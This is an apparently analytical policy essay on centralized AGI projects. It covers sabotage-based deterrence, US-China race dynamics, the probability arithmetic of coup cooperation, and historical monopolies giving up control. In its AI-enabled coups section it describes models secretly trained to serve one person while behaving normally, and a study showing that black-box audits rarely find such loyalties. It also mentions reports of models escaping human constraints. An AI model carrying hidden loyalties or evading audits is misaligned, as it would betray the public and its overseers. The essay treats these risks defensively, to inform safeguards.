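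*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state bidding for dominance through AI would have to expect sabotage by its rivals, which should deter it from trying. The paper reasons that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disarm even a nuclear power. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use the AI peacefully, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the AI. They could act in time because frontier training depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide.

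Rivals could escalate gradually from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a US "Manhattan Project" would provoke this response, because China would notice the project and would not wait to see whether it led to American domination or a loss of control. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that protecting every weak point would make a developer much less competitive.

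If this is right, a central project would have less time than its supporters expect, but its rivals might force it to be cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on which projects are unacceptable, allowing inspections and building data centres far from cities.

### Detection, timing and escalation

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that AI improves in small steps, so a rival may never find a clear moment to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the theory of superintelligence deterrence assumes.

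Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this line comes at about the last possible moment to respond, and that even developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be. Inspections would help a rival see more, but MIRI notes that the rival would have to threaten sabotage to obtain them, and it cannot tie that threat to a line it cannot yet monitor.

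Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague red lines can still work. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has tested that threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

Suppose a rival takes two months to notice that a project has automated its research, decide what to do and attack. If efficiency triples each year, the project's methods become 1.2 times as efficient in that time. In Forethought's example of an intelligence explosion, they become nearly seven times as efficient. Deterrence is therefore most reliable when progress is slow and a rival has the least to fear.

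An attack might also achieve little. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. An AI developer can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it only makes a bid for dominance harder and shows that a rival is serious. However, a delay caused by sabotage improves safety less than a voluntary pause, because the project would spend the time restoring its systems and guarding against the next attack.

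The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to some cyberattacks, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion, or if a crisis over Taiwan had already begun. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about countries such as Russia, whose weak AI industry gives it fewer options. If Russia lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leading models, it might choose preventive war instead.

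Some RAND analysts draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry more resilient so that an attack would achieve less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep data centres vulnerable because they think this vulnerability restrains each side, so a government cannot fully follow both their advice and that of the RAND analysts.

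### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the beliefs that justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. Someone who wants the United States to race must believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. The paper does not try to show that these beliefs are true.

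If both beliefs are true, China has the same reason to fear an American project that Americans have to fear a Chinese one. It could try to steal the technology, and if it succeeded, the project would lose its lead. If the project were too secure for that, China would have a stronger reason to attack it. The project could avoid a serious risk of war only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it might win the race itself. If China were ignorant, there would be no reason to race it, and the project's data centres and energy use would be hard to conceal. If China thought it could win, the race would have to be close, so the project would have no spare time for safety.

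A lead long enough to allow a careful pause may also be long enough to frighten a rival into attacking, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to centralize development to gain a lead.

The same beliefs imply that losing control of the AI would be more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat every army would also threaten its own makers. Katzke and Futerman also think it could gain such an advantage only by improving extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.

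Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They illustrate this with payoffs for one country:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other country will too. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

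The result depends on how much leaders value winning alone. If they valued it at 9 instead of 2, with mutual restraint still worth 10, a country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If they valued it at more than 10, racing would always be the better choice. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a president who says this may value winning alone at more than 2.

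Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about distinguishing a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. They expect such a project to need the very largest data centres and to have few links to the rest of the economy. But companies can use the same data centres to serve customers and to automate their own research. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better methods would reduce the computing power a dangerous project needs.

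The argument is strongest against people who want a race because they expect total victory. A government that expects AI to bring only a modest advantage can reject the argument, but it also has less reason to centralize development.

### China in late 2026

Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, and it does not publicly describe superintelligence as a contest with the United States. Rendall and colleagues cite research that traces most claims of such a race to American sources, including technology companies that lobby against regulation. China's public behaviour is limited evidence, because it would not reveal a secret project. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

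China has far less computing power at its largest sites than the United States. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (6 November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. If better methods tripled China's efficiency each year, they would make up for a gap of that size in about two and a half years. In Forethought's example of an intelligence explosion, they would do so in less than three months. The estimate compares single sites, not each country's total computing power.

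The shortage of chips also limits what China could gain by merging its developers, because a merger would pool their existing computers without adding any. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that Beijing has little need to take over its companies because it can steer them through model registration, data rules, government contracts and the allocation of computing power. A seizure could also drive away the researchers it depends on. Of the conditions the article lists under which Beijing might go further, perhaps the most important is evidence that an American or allied laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with different priorities. An American AGI project could provide that evidence. Even then, Beijing would probably tighten licensing and supervision before any formal takeover, according to the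 article.

China has also created its own international organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The organization is outside the United Nations system, though the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

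*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state media report, describes the organization's purpose as making AI beneficial, safe and fair. This is a programme for governance and access, not a joint AGI project. Like the Soviet Union's Intersputnik, it gives countries outside the American-led group an alternative to join. Washington appears to take it seriously. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft US letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's AI framework.

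A more hopeful sign is the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published that November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Mutual restraint requires both sides to fear losing control of AI. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it suggests that some people close to China's leadership have that fear.

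Each government also treats the other's supervision of its companies as preparation for conflict. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the company's engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let companies' safety rules limit national security. American analysts often assume that Beijing has effectively nationalized its laboratories, but the article finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry.

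### Allies and middle powers

The June 2026 directive that took Fable 5 offline also treated citizens of allied countries as a risk. On 25 June, while the model was still unavailable, the US announced plans to expand Pax Silica, its AI partnership with other countries (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Governments could therefore see, in the same month, that the US was offering them partnership and that it could cut them off.

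The Cairo Review expects the directive to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because Washington cannot switch off a model that runs on someone else's computers. That would weaken any central project that relied on controlling access, because a country that already had a capable model would have less reason to accept the project's terms.

Most of the published reaction concerns how to become less dependent. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says middle powers (influential countries without a frontier AI industry comparable to America's or China's) are anxious about their cybersecurity and argues that they are stronger together. In September, McElroy's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) saw similar thinking behind Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's visit to Europe. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle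 power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep a real choice of technology.

A joint frontier laboratory would be the most ambitious way to do this. It would resemble the European laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues proposed, with Britain and Canada as partners. It might protect its members from being cut off, but it would add a developer to the race. It would help them bargain only if Washington believed they could catch up.

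Some European writers instead propose trading what middle powers already have, by offering American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks for data centres in return for access to their models. Caffarra (2026) objects in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* that this would only make Europe more dependent. The June directive supports her objection, since a data centre in Europe would not have kept Fable 5 available if the company had to obey an order from Washington.

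Middle powers might do more for safety as inspectors. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, suggests that they could test models independently and verify agreements as neutral parties. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, a trusted inspector could give the United States and China the confidence each needs to hold back. Middle powers would need expertise and access for this role, but not a frontier model of their own.

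### Provocation and promises

A US government project would be the most provocative form. The government running it would command the armed forces, secrecy would encourage rivals to assume the worst, and its supporters have said its purpose is to win. Government control of private companies would be less provocative at first, but Chinese analysts already see the government and the companies as closely linked. A single company that pulled ahead would look much the same to Beijing once it worked for the Pentagon. Foreign shareholders, as in Bostrom's proposal, would give other countries a stake in the company's success, but a share of the profits would not reassure a government that feared for its nuclear deterrent.

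Licensing American developers would be the least threatening option, especially with a speed limit that other countries could observe. It would not stop foreign developers, but it would give China some evidence of American restraint before China had to decide whether to hold back.

An Intelsat for AGI would include the allies who supply the chip industry and exclude China, at least initially. Beijing might reasonably see it as primarily a chip embargo. Forethought's proposal to offer profits, models and protection to countries "in good standing" is meant to soften this. A worldwide consortium like MAGIC could exclude the fewest countries, but it would also be the harshest on any that refused to join, because its members would restrict chip supplies to them. Whether it was provocative would depend on whether China helped write the rules.

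The project would also have to make promises that outsiders could believe. An offer of access to its models has been weak since June 2026, when Washington showed that it could withdraw access in an evening. A promise not to use the AI against other countries is weaker still, since nobody could enforce it once the project had a decisive strategic advantage. Outsiders could rely more on benefits they received in advance, such as chips or copies of less capable models that they could run themselves, though these would also help them race to build AGI.

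Hendrycks and colleagues' approach suggests another kind of promise. The project could protect its weights from thieves but leave its buildings exposed, so that a rival could destroy them if the project broke an agreement. Foreign inspectors could check the size of training runs and whether AI was doing the research unsupervised. Katzke and Futerman note that such openness can reveal secrets that weaken a country's security, which was one reason the Baruch Plan failed. Inspectors who counted chips and measured electricity use would learn much less than inspectors who read the code. But their counts would become a worse measure of the danger as methods improved, and a legal limit on computing power has the same problem.

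## How many people must cooperate to misuse a central project

Foreign governments would worry about what the leaders of a central project might do with it, and the citizens of its own country should too. The risk depends heavily on how many other people those leaders would need. Past rulers who seized power needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of these people could refuse or reveal the plan.

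### How coups have depended on other people

In episode *46* of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, part of the armed forces removes the government, usually within days. In an executive coup, a leader who legally holds office removes the checks on their own power, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson considers mature democracies fairly safe from military coups but less safe from executive coups, one of which ended a long-standing democracy in Venezuela.

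A coup can succeed with only minority support. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that officers mostly join the side they expect to win, because they don't want to fight soldiers from their own country. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Davidson reasons that a tenth of an army could prevail even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, as long as they didn't know their colleagues felt the same way.

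By the same logic, a stronger side can lose. In the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters cancelled their attack on parliament because they doubted their troops would obey.

The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and that Singh underrates the role of beliefs and civilians. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers lost their support once the emperor ordered the army to stop them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Refusal seems to spread when people can see others refusing.

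South Korea provides a recent example. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several officers who obstructed him. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled flights over Seoul, refused the troops' helicopters three times because nobody would clearly explain their purpose, which delayed them by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to remove lawmakers from the building but told his soldiers to wait on the other side of a bridge. The legal director of one army corps called the martial law unconstitutional, and her corps sent no troops, although others did. By 1:02 a.m., enough lawmakers had arrived to demand an end to martial law.

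Some of these people followed one order but refused another. Prosecutors arrested the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, on the accusation that he had sent troops to parliament (Fortune, 2024), but he said he had not passed on an order to drag lawmakers out (OPB, *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment vote*, 2024). The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but would not arrest its members. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that in February 2026 a trial court sentenced the police chief to 12 years in prison and Yoon to life, and that both Yoon and the prosecution appealed.

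### Three ways AI could replace them

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), describes three ways AI could let a small group seize power.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with systems that follow the leader's instructions. Davidson told AXRP that under current US law it might be completely legal to program military robots to obey the commander in chief. In Seoul, software with such instructions would have cleared the helicopters to fly at the first request. AI could also replace workers who might otherwise make a country ungovernable. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent.

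The second is secret loyalty. Someone inside a developer could train a model to behave normally in ordinary use but serve one person at critical moments. Every army or ministry that adopted the model would then be using a system secretly loyal to that person. Davidson thinks secret loyalty in 10% of military systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Secret loyalties are hard to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) built models of three sizes with hidden loyalties and tested whether auditors could find them without looking inside the models. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but still seldom succeeded. Checking the training data was much more reliable. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems already in use downplay their own creators' controversies more than other companies'.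 That is only weak evidence of secret loyalty, because a model could pick up such a bias without anyone intending it.

The third is exclusive access to the strongest models. An executive coup usually involves a long contest between a leader and the courts, legislators and parties that oppose him. If only the leader's circle had AI that could plan strategy, write propaganda and break into computers, its opponents would be at a great disadvantage.

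People with exclusive access to a project's AI might be able to misuse it without giving an illegal order that someone could refuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone hears.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter by the pseudonymous nonplus, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders are less likely, at about 8% in total, because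 a company would have to get past its own government. These figures are largely one person's gut estimates.

### Who would have to agree

The table shows the smallest group that could plausibly misuse each form of project, assuming AI has already replaced most of the other people a coup would need.

| Form | Institutions that must take part | People who must agree | Who could still stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
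| US government project | The White House and the project | The president, the project director and a few engineers | Congress, courts and inspectors general, if they found out |
| Private companies under government control | The White House and at least one leading company | The president, a chief executive and a few engineers | Other companies with equally good models |
| Consortium with split keys | Six of nine governments | Six leaders and the officials who hold their keys | Any four governments |
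| One dominant company | The company | The chief executive and a few engineers | The board and the home government |
| Several licensed companies | Most of the leading companies | Several chief executives and a few engineers at each | Any strong company that refused, and the regulator |

The consortium looks safest, but only while governments need each other's keys to use the model. If the United States could copy the working model from a data centre on its own territory, the group that must cooperate to misuse it might shrink to the president, the contractor's chief executive and whoever controlled the building. A laboratory run like CERN, without split keys, would depend on its director much as a company depends on its chief executive.

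Having several licensed companies protects against misuse only while they are roughly equal. If one pulled far ahead, its chief executive would no longer need the others' cooperation to misuse AGI.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose that each person asked to join a plot would agree with a probability of 0.2. The figure is invented, but it shows how much the rules matter. If three named people must all agree, and they decide independently, the chance that they do is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If at least six of nine key-holders must agree, it is

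Σ C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9−k), for k from 6 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. This comes to about 0.3%.

These numbers are this low only if people decide independently. A president who wanted to misuse a project would look for a director who agreed, and that director would look for willing engineers. The chance that they all agree then approaches 20%, the chance that the president wants to misuse the project. Requiring nine key-holders would add little protection if one leader had appointed them and could replace them.

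The plotters' chances also depend on whether they need particular people. If any three of the nine would do, there is a 26% chance that enough of them are willing, compared with 0.8% if the plotters need three specific people. Engineers are usually easier to replace than key-holders, and a leader who needs any three from a staff of 100 can almost certainly find them, though he may have to ask many people first.

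A crisis can also make people more likely to agree at the same time. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an emergency, such as a foreign attack, that raises each person's probability of agreeing from 0.2 to 0.8. The chance that three named people all agree is then 5.8%. The chance that at least six of nine agree is 9.4%, about 30 times as high as it would be if each person's probability stayed at 0.2. The key-holders may also behave like Singh's officers and join whichever side they expect to win, which would make their decisions even less independent.

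Suppose several companies are developing AGI under one president, and the president and each chief executive independently have a 20% chance of agreeing to a coup. If the president needs one particular chief executive, the chance that both agree is 4%. If any one of three would do, the chance rises to 9.8%, and if he needs all three, it falls to 0.16%. With five companies, any one of which would do, it is 13.4%. Having several companies therefore makes a coup harder if their models can counter one another, and easier if a single company's model is enough. This is a reason to doubt that competition protects the public during an intelligence explosion, when the first company to agree might soon be far ahead.

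Strict rules can also prevent legitimate use. With nine key-holders and a threshold of six, any four can stop the project from using its model, perhaps to defend against an attack. If each would wrongly refuse a legitimate request with a probability of 0.2, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Keys needed, out of nine | Chance that enough agree to misuse | Chance that too many refuse a legitimate use |
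|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |

A project can set different thresholds for different actions. It could require seven keys to change whom the AI obeys, which is rarely urgent, but far fewer to pause the system.

### Whether a plot would leak

People who would not openly refuse might still talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how quickly secrets escape. He assumed that each of N people who know a secret has the same small probability, p, of exposing it in a given year. The chance of exposure within t years is then

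L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one member exposes the secret in a given year, from three scandals: the mass surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, the FBI's misleading forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million. At the lowest rate, a group can have at most 2,531 members if it wants to keep the chance of exposure below 5% over five years, and at most 125 over a century.

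If 1,000 people in a project knew of a plot, the formula gives a 2% chance of exposure within five years at the lowest rate and a 66% chance at the highest. If only ten knew, the chance would be about 1% even at the highest rate. The uncertainty about p therefore matters a great deal when many people know of the plot, but hardly at all when only a few do.

Commenters in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), including the economist Richard Tol, objected to the equations, and one called the input values "completely unsupportable". Grimes published a correction to the formula for groups whose size changes over time. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

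The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises more basic objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Grimes studied only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that did not, and this probably makes his estimate of p too high. But he also counted whole organizations as conspirators, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency. That makes the estimate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

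Hagen also repeats the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing; they were insiders who discovered it. Whether a plot stays secret therefore depends partly on how many colleagues outside it could come across the evidence. A project that let many employees see how its models were trained would be harder to misuse, but easier to steal from.

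A plot also only has to stay secret until it succeeds. Even at Grimes's highest leak rate, 1,000 people would have only a 5% chance of exposing it within three months, and during an intelligence explosion three months might be enough. Officials can also deny a leak or, as the Manhattan Project did, tell most staff too little to have anything to leak.

### Fewer staff, fewer people to refuse

AI already does much of the work inside the leading companies. Walsh (2026) reports in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that AI has written 80% of Claude's codebase. People still direct and check that work, but a project that automated its research could run with far fewer people.

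Suppose each employee who could discover a plot has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 99.5% with 50 such employees, 65% with ten, and 27% with three. Automation could remove most of this protection before anyone gave an illegal order, because the project no longer needed the staff.

AI systems could in principle refuse illegal orders in employees' place. Developers can train them to do so, and nobody can bribe them or threaten their families. But a thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same decision, so they would provide about as much protection as one person. Whoever controlled the training could also train the model to stop refusing. Anthropic's two bans on military uses of Claude were only contract terms, which Claude itself did not enforce.

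It is also unclear what obeying the law would mean in a crisis. Yoon argued that he had a constitutional power to declare martial law. The court that convicted him 14 months later agreed that the power exists but ruled that he had used it to destroy the constitutional order. On the night of the declaration, some Korean officers thought the orders were illegal and others carried them out, so part of the army stayed away. If one AI model had run every unit, either all of the units would have refused or none would have.

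A project can vet ten people more thoroughly than 1,000, and a smaller staff gives foreign spies fewer people to recruit. But the secrecy that keeps model weights from spies also hides misconduct, so a project that cut its staff for security would need more outside inspection.

### Institutional safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, whoever gives the order, and to audit models for secret loyalties. They also want more than one institution to have access to the best models, so that Congress and the courts could have AI as capable as the executive's. They argue that the armed forces should spread control of their AI systems so that no official controls too large a share.

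The important decisions are who may change the model's instructions, give it unusual access or switch off its monitoring. Requiring several people to approve these changes helps only if different institutions choose those people. If the president, Congress and the courts each appointed one of three key-holders, the group might come close to the 0.8% in the example, while nine presidential appointees might come close to 20%. The protection would also disappear if the president could dismiss all three key-holders.

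A project should record every instruction to its most capable systems, including those from its leaders, and an outside body should keep a copy that the leaders cannot erase. The records would deter some plotters and help a whistleblower prove a leak was true, but they would not stop a takeover that succeeded before anyone read them.

The tests of secretly loyal models imply that auditors need the training data as well as the finished model. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticized the White House accord of September 2026 for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and naming no public authority to receive reports. The companies later committed to hiring outside auditors, which meets only part of that criticism.

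**Whistleblower protection.** *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden's argument that people expose a plot when doing so brings them little harm and high rewards. Legal protection reduces the harm. Suppose that a leader needs three willing engineers and asks people one at a time, each with a 20% chance of agreeing. If a quarter of those who refuse also report him, he has a 12.5% chance of finding three before the first report. If protection raises that share to half, his chance falls to 3.7%.

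Protecting staff who report misuse would be hardest in a classified government project. Staff would need the right to go directly to a committee of Congress whose members had clearance, without asking their superiors. The committee would also need its own experts and the authority to suspend the project while it investigated.

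## Whether technology monopolies have given up control

People might accept a central AGI project more readily if they expected its owners to share control once the dangerous period was over. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, promises permanent terms within five years of AGI. Some holders of technology monopolies have given up control, but most gave up only the commercial part and kept whatever mattered most for security.

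| Date | Holder | Gave up | Kept | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 and 1964 | US government (atomic energy) | Its monopoly on reactors and technical data, then on owning nuclear fuel | Bombs, licensing, control over fuel | Foreign rivals, prestige, industry demand |
| 1956 | AT&T (telephones) | Royalties on existing patents, the right to enter other industries | Its factories, laboratories and phone companies | An antitrust lawsuit |
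| 1984 | AT&T | 22 local phone companies | Long-distance lines, factories, laboratories | A second lawsuit, the wish to sell computers |
| 1990–91 | South Africa (nuclear weapons) | Six bombs and part of a seventh | Enrichment technology and the uranium | The end of the Cold War, isolation, the approach of majority rule |
| 2000 | US government (GPS) | Deliberate errors in the civilian signal | The satellites, the ability to deny signals in one region | Commerce, little military cost |
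| 2016 | US government (internet names and numbers) | Approval of changes to the master list of domains | A seat on an advisory committee | An old promise, pressure from the internet's technical bodies |

### Atomic energy

Under the US government's 1946 nuclear monopoly, companies could not own reactors or see most of the technical data. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the loosening of the monopoly in 1954 mostly to fear of falling behind. Britain was making quick progress with nuclear power, and officials worried that countries short of electricity would turn to the Soviet Union if it took the lead. President Eisenhower also wanted to show that the technology had peaceful uses, and companies told Congress that they could do little until it relaxed the secrecy rules.

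The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) stressed that the government would keep the "necessary control" of it. The government never offered to share the making of bombs.

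Opening the monopoly weakened safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the industry as well as regulate it, and one commissioner warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might end nuclear power before it got started. The Commission then let a group of utilities build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite its own safety advisers' reservations. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974. A government that opened an AGI monopoly to private firms could face the same conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it.

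### AT&T and its patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. The government wanted to split Western Electric into three competing companies, all independent of AT&T.

The Department of Defense lobbied against this because it relied on AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs. After Eisenhower took office, his attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. The case was settled in January 1956 by a consent decree, which a court could enforce. The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license its existing patents for free and its later ones for reasonable royalties, and barred it from any business outside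 telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of the free licences in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. To avoid counting inventions that AT&T might have patented differently because of the lawsuit, they used only patents from before 1949. They matched 4,533 of these with about 70,000 other patents that were the same age, in the same technical field, and had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. They compared how often other companies' new patents cited each group.

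Over five years, citations of the AT&T patents rose 17% more than citations of the matched ones. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, old companies. None of the rise came from telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit targeted. In the published version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

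AT&T's local phone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor that could use AT&T's patents for free had few customers. A central AGI project could similarly stay dominant if it published its training methods but held most of the chips.

AT&T also gave up less under the decree than the number of patents suggests. A US patent then lasted 17 years, and the patents AT&T had to license had 7.5 years left on average. Some of the benefit may not have depended on free licences. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found that the use of transistor technology increased sharply after AT&T began to license it on standard terms in 1952, while the lawsuit was still pending, and that a later cut in royalties brought no further increase.

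### The break-up of 1984

By the 1970s MCI was competing with AT&T in long-distance calls, but it needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the departments of Defense and Commerce wanted President Reagan to drop the case, but William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, continued it. In September 1981 the trial judge, Harold Greene, wrote that the government's evidence showed that AT&T had broken the law in several ways. AT&T settled four months later.

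On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which held about two-thirds of its assets, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *AT&T Breakup*. The local companies were the least profitable part of the business. AT&T kept its long-distance lines, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The settlement also cancelled the 1956 ban, which allowed AT&T to sell computers. Many newspapers reported the deal as a victory for the company.

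Breaking up AT&T took 35 years from the first lawsuit, and the separation did not last. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) barred AT&T from buying back any of the local telephone companies it gave up. Congress replaced that judgment with a telecommunications law in 1996, and in 2005 one of those companies bought AT&T and took its name.

### GPS and the internet's address book

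The US military built the Global Positioning System and deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that this would end at midnight on 1 May, six years before the deadline he had promised in 1996. The change made civilian positions up to ten times more accurate.

The Secretary of Defense recommended ending Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals. The military had shown that it could deny the signals in a single region, so degrading them worldwide added little security. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) forecast that the market for GPS products would double within three years, from $8 billion to more than $16 billion. Europe was also planning its own satellite system, and Aviation Today's *The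 Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reported a rumour that Clinton wanted to undercut it. Other rumours attributed the decision to Vice President Gore's election campaign. Because the rumours conflict, they are weak evidence of motive.

In 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites without the feature that degrades the signal, according to its page *Selective Availability*. A later president who wanted to bring the errors back therefore could not use the feature on those satellites.

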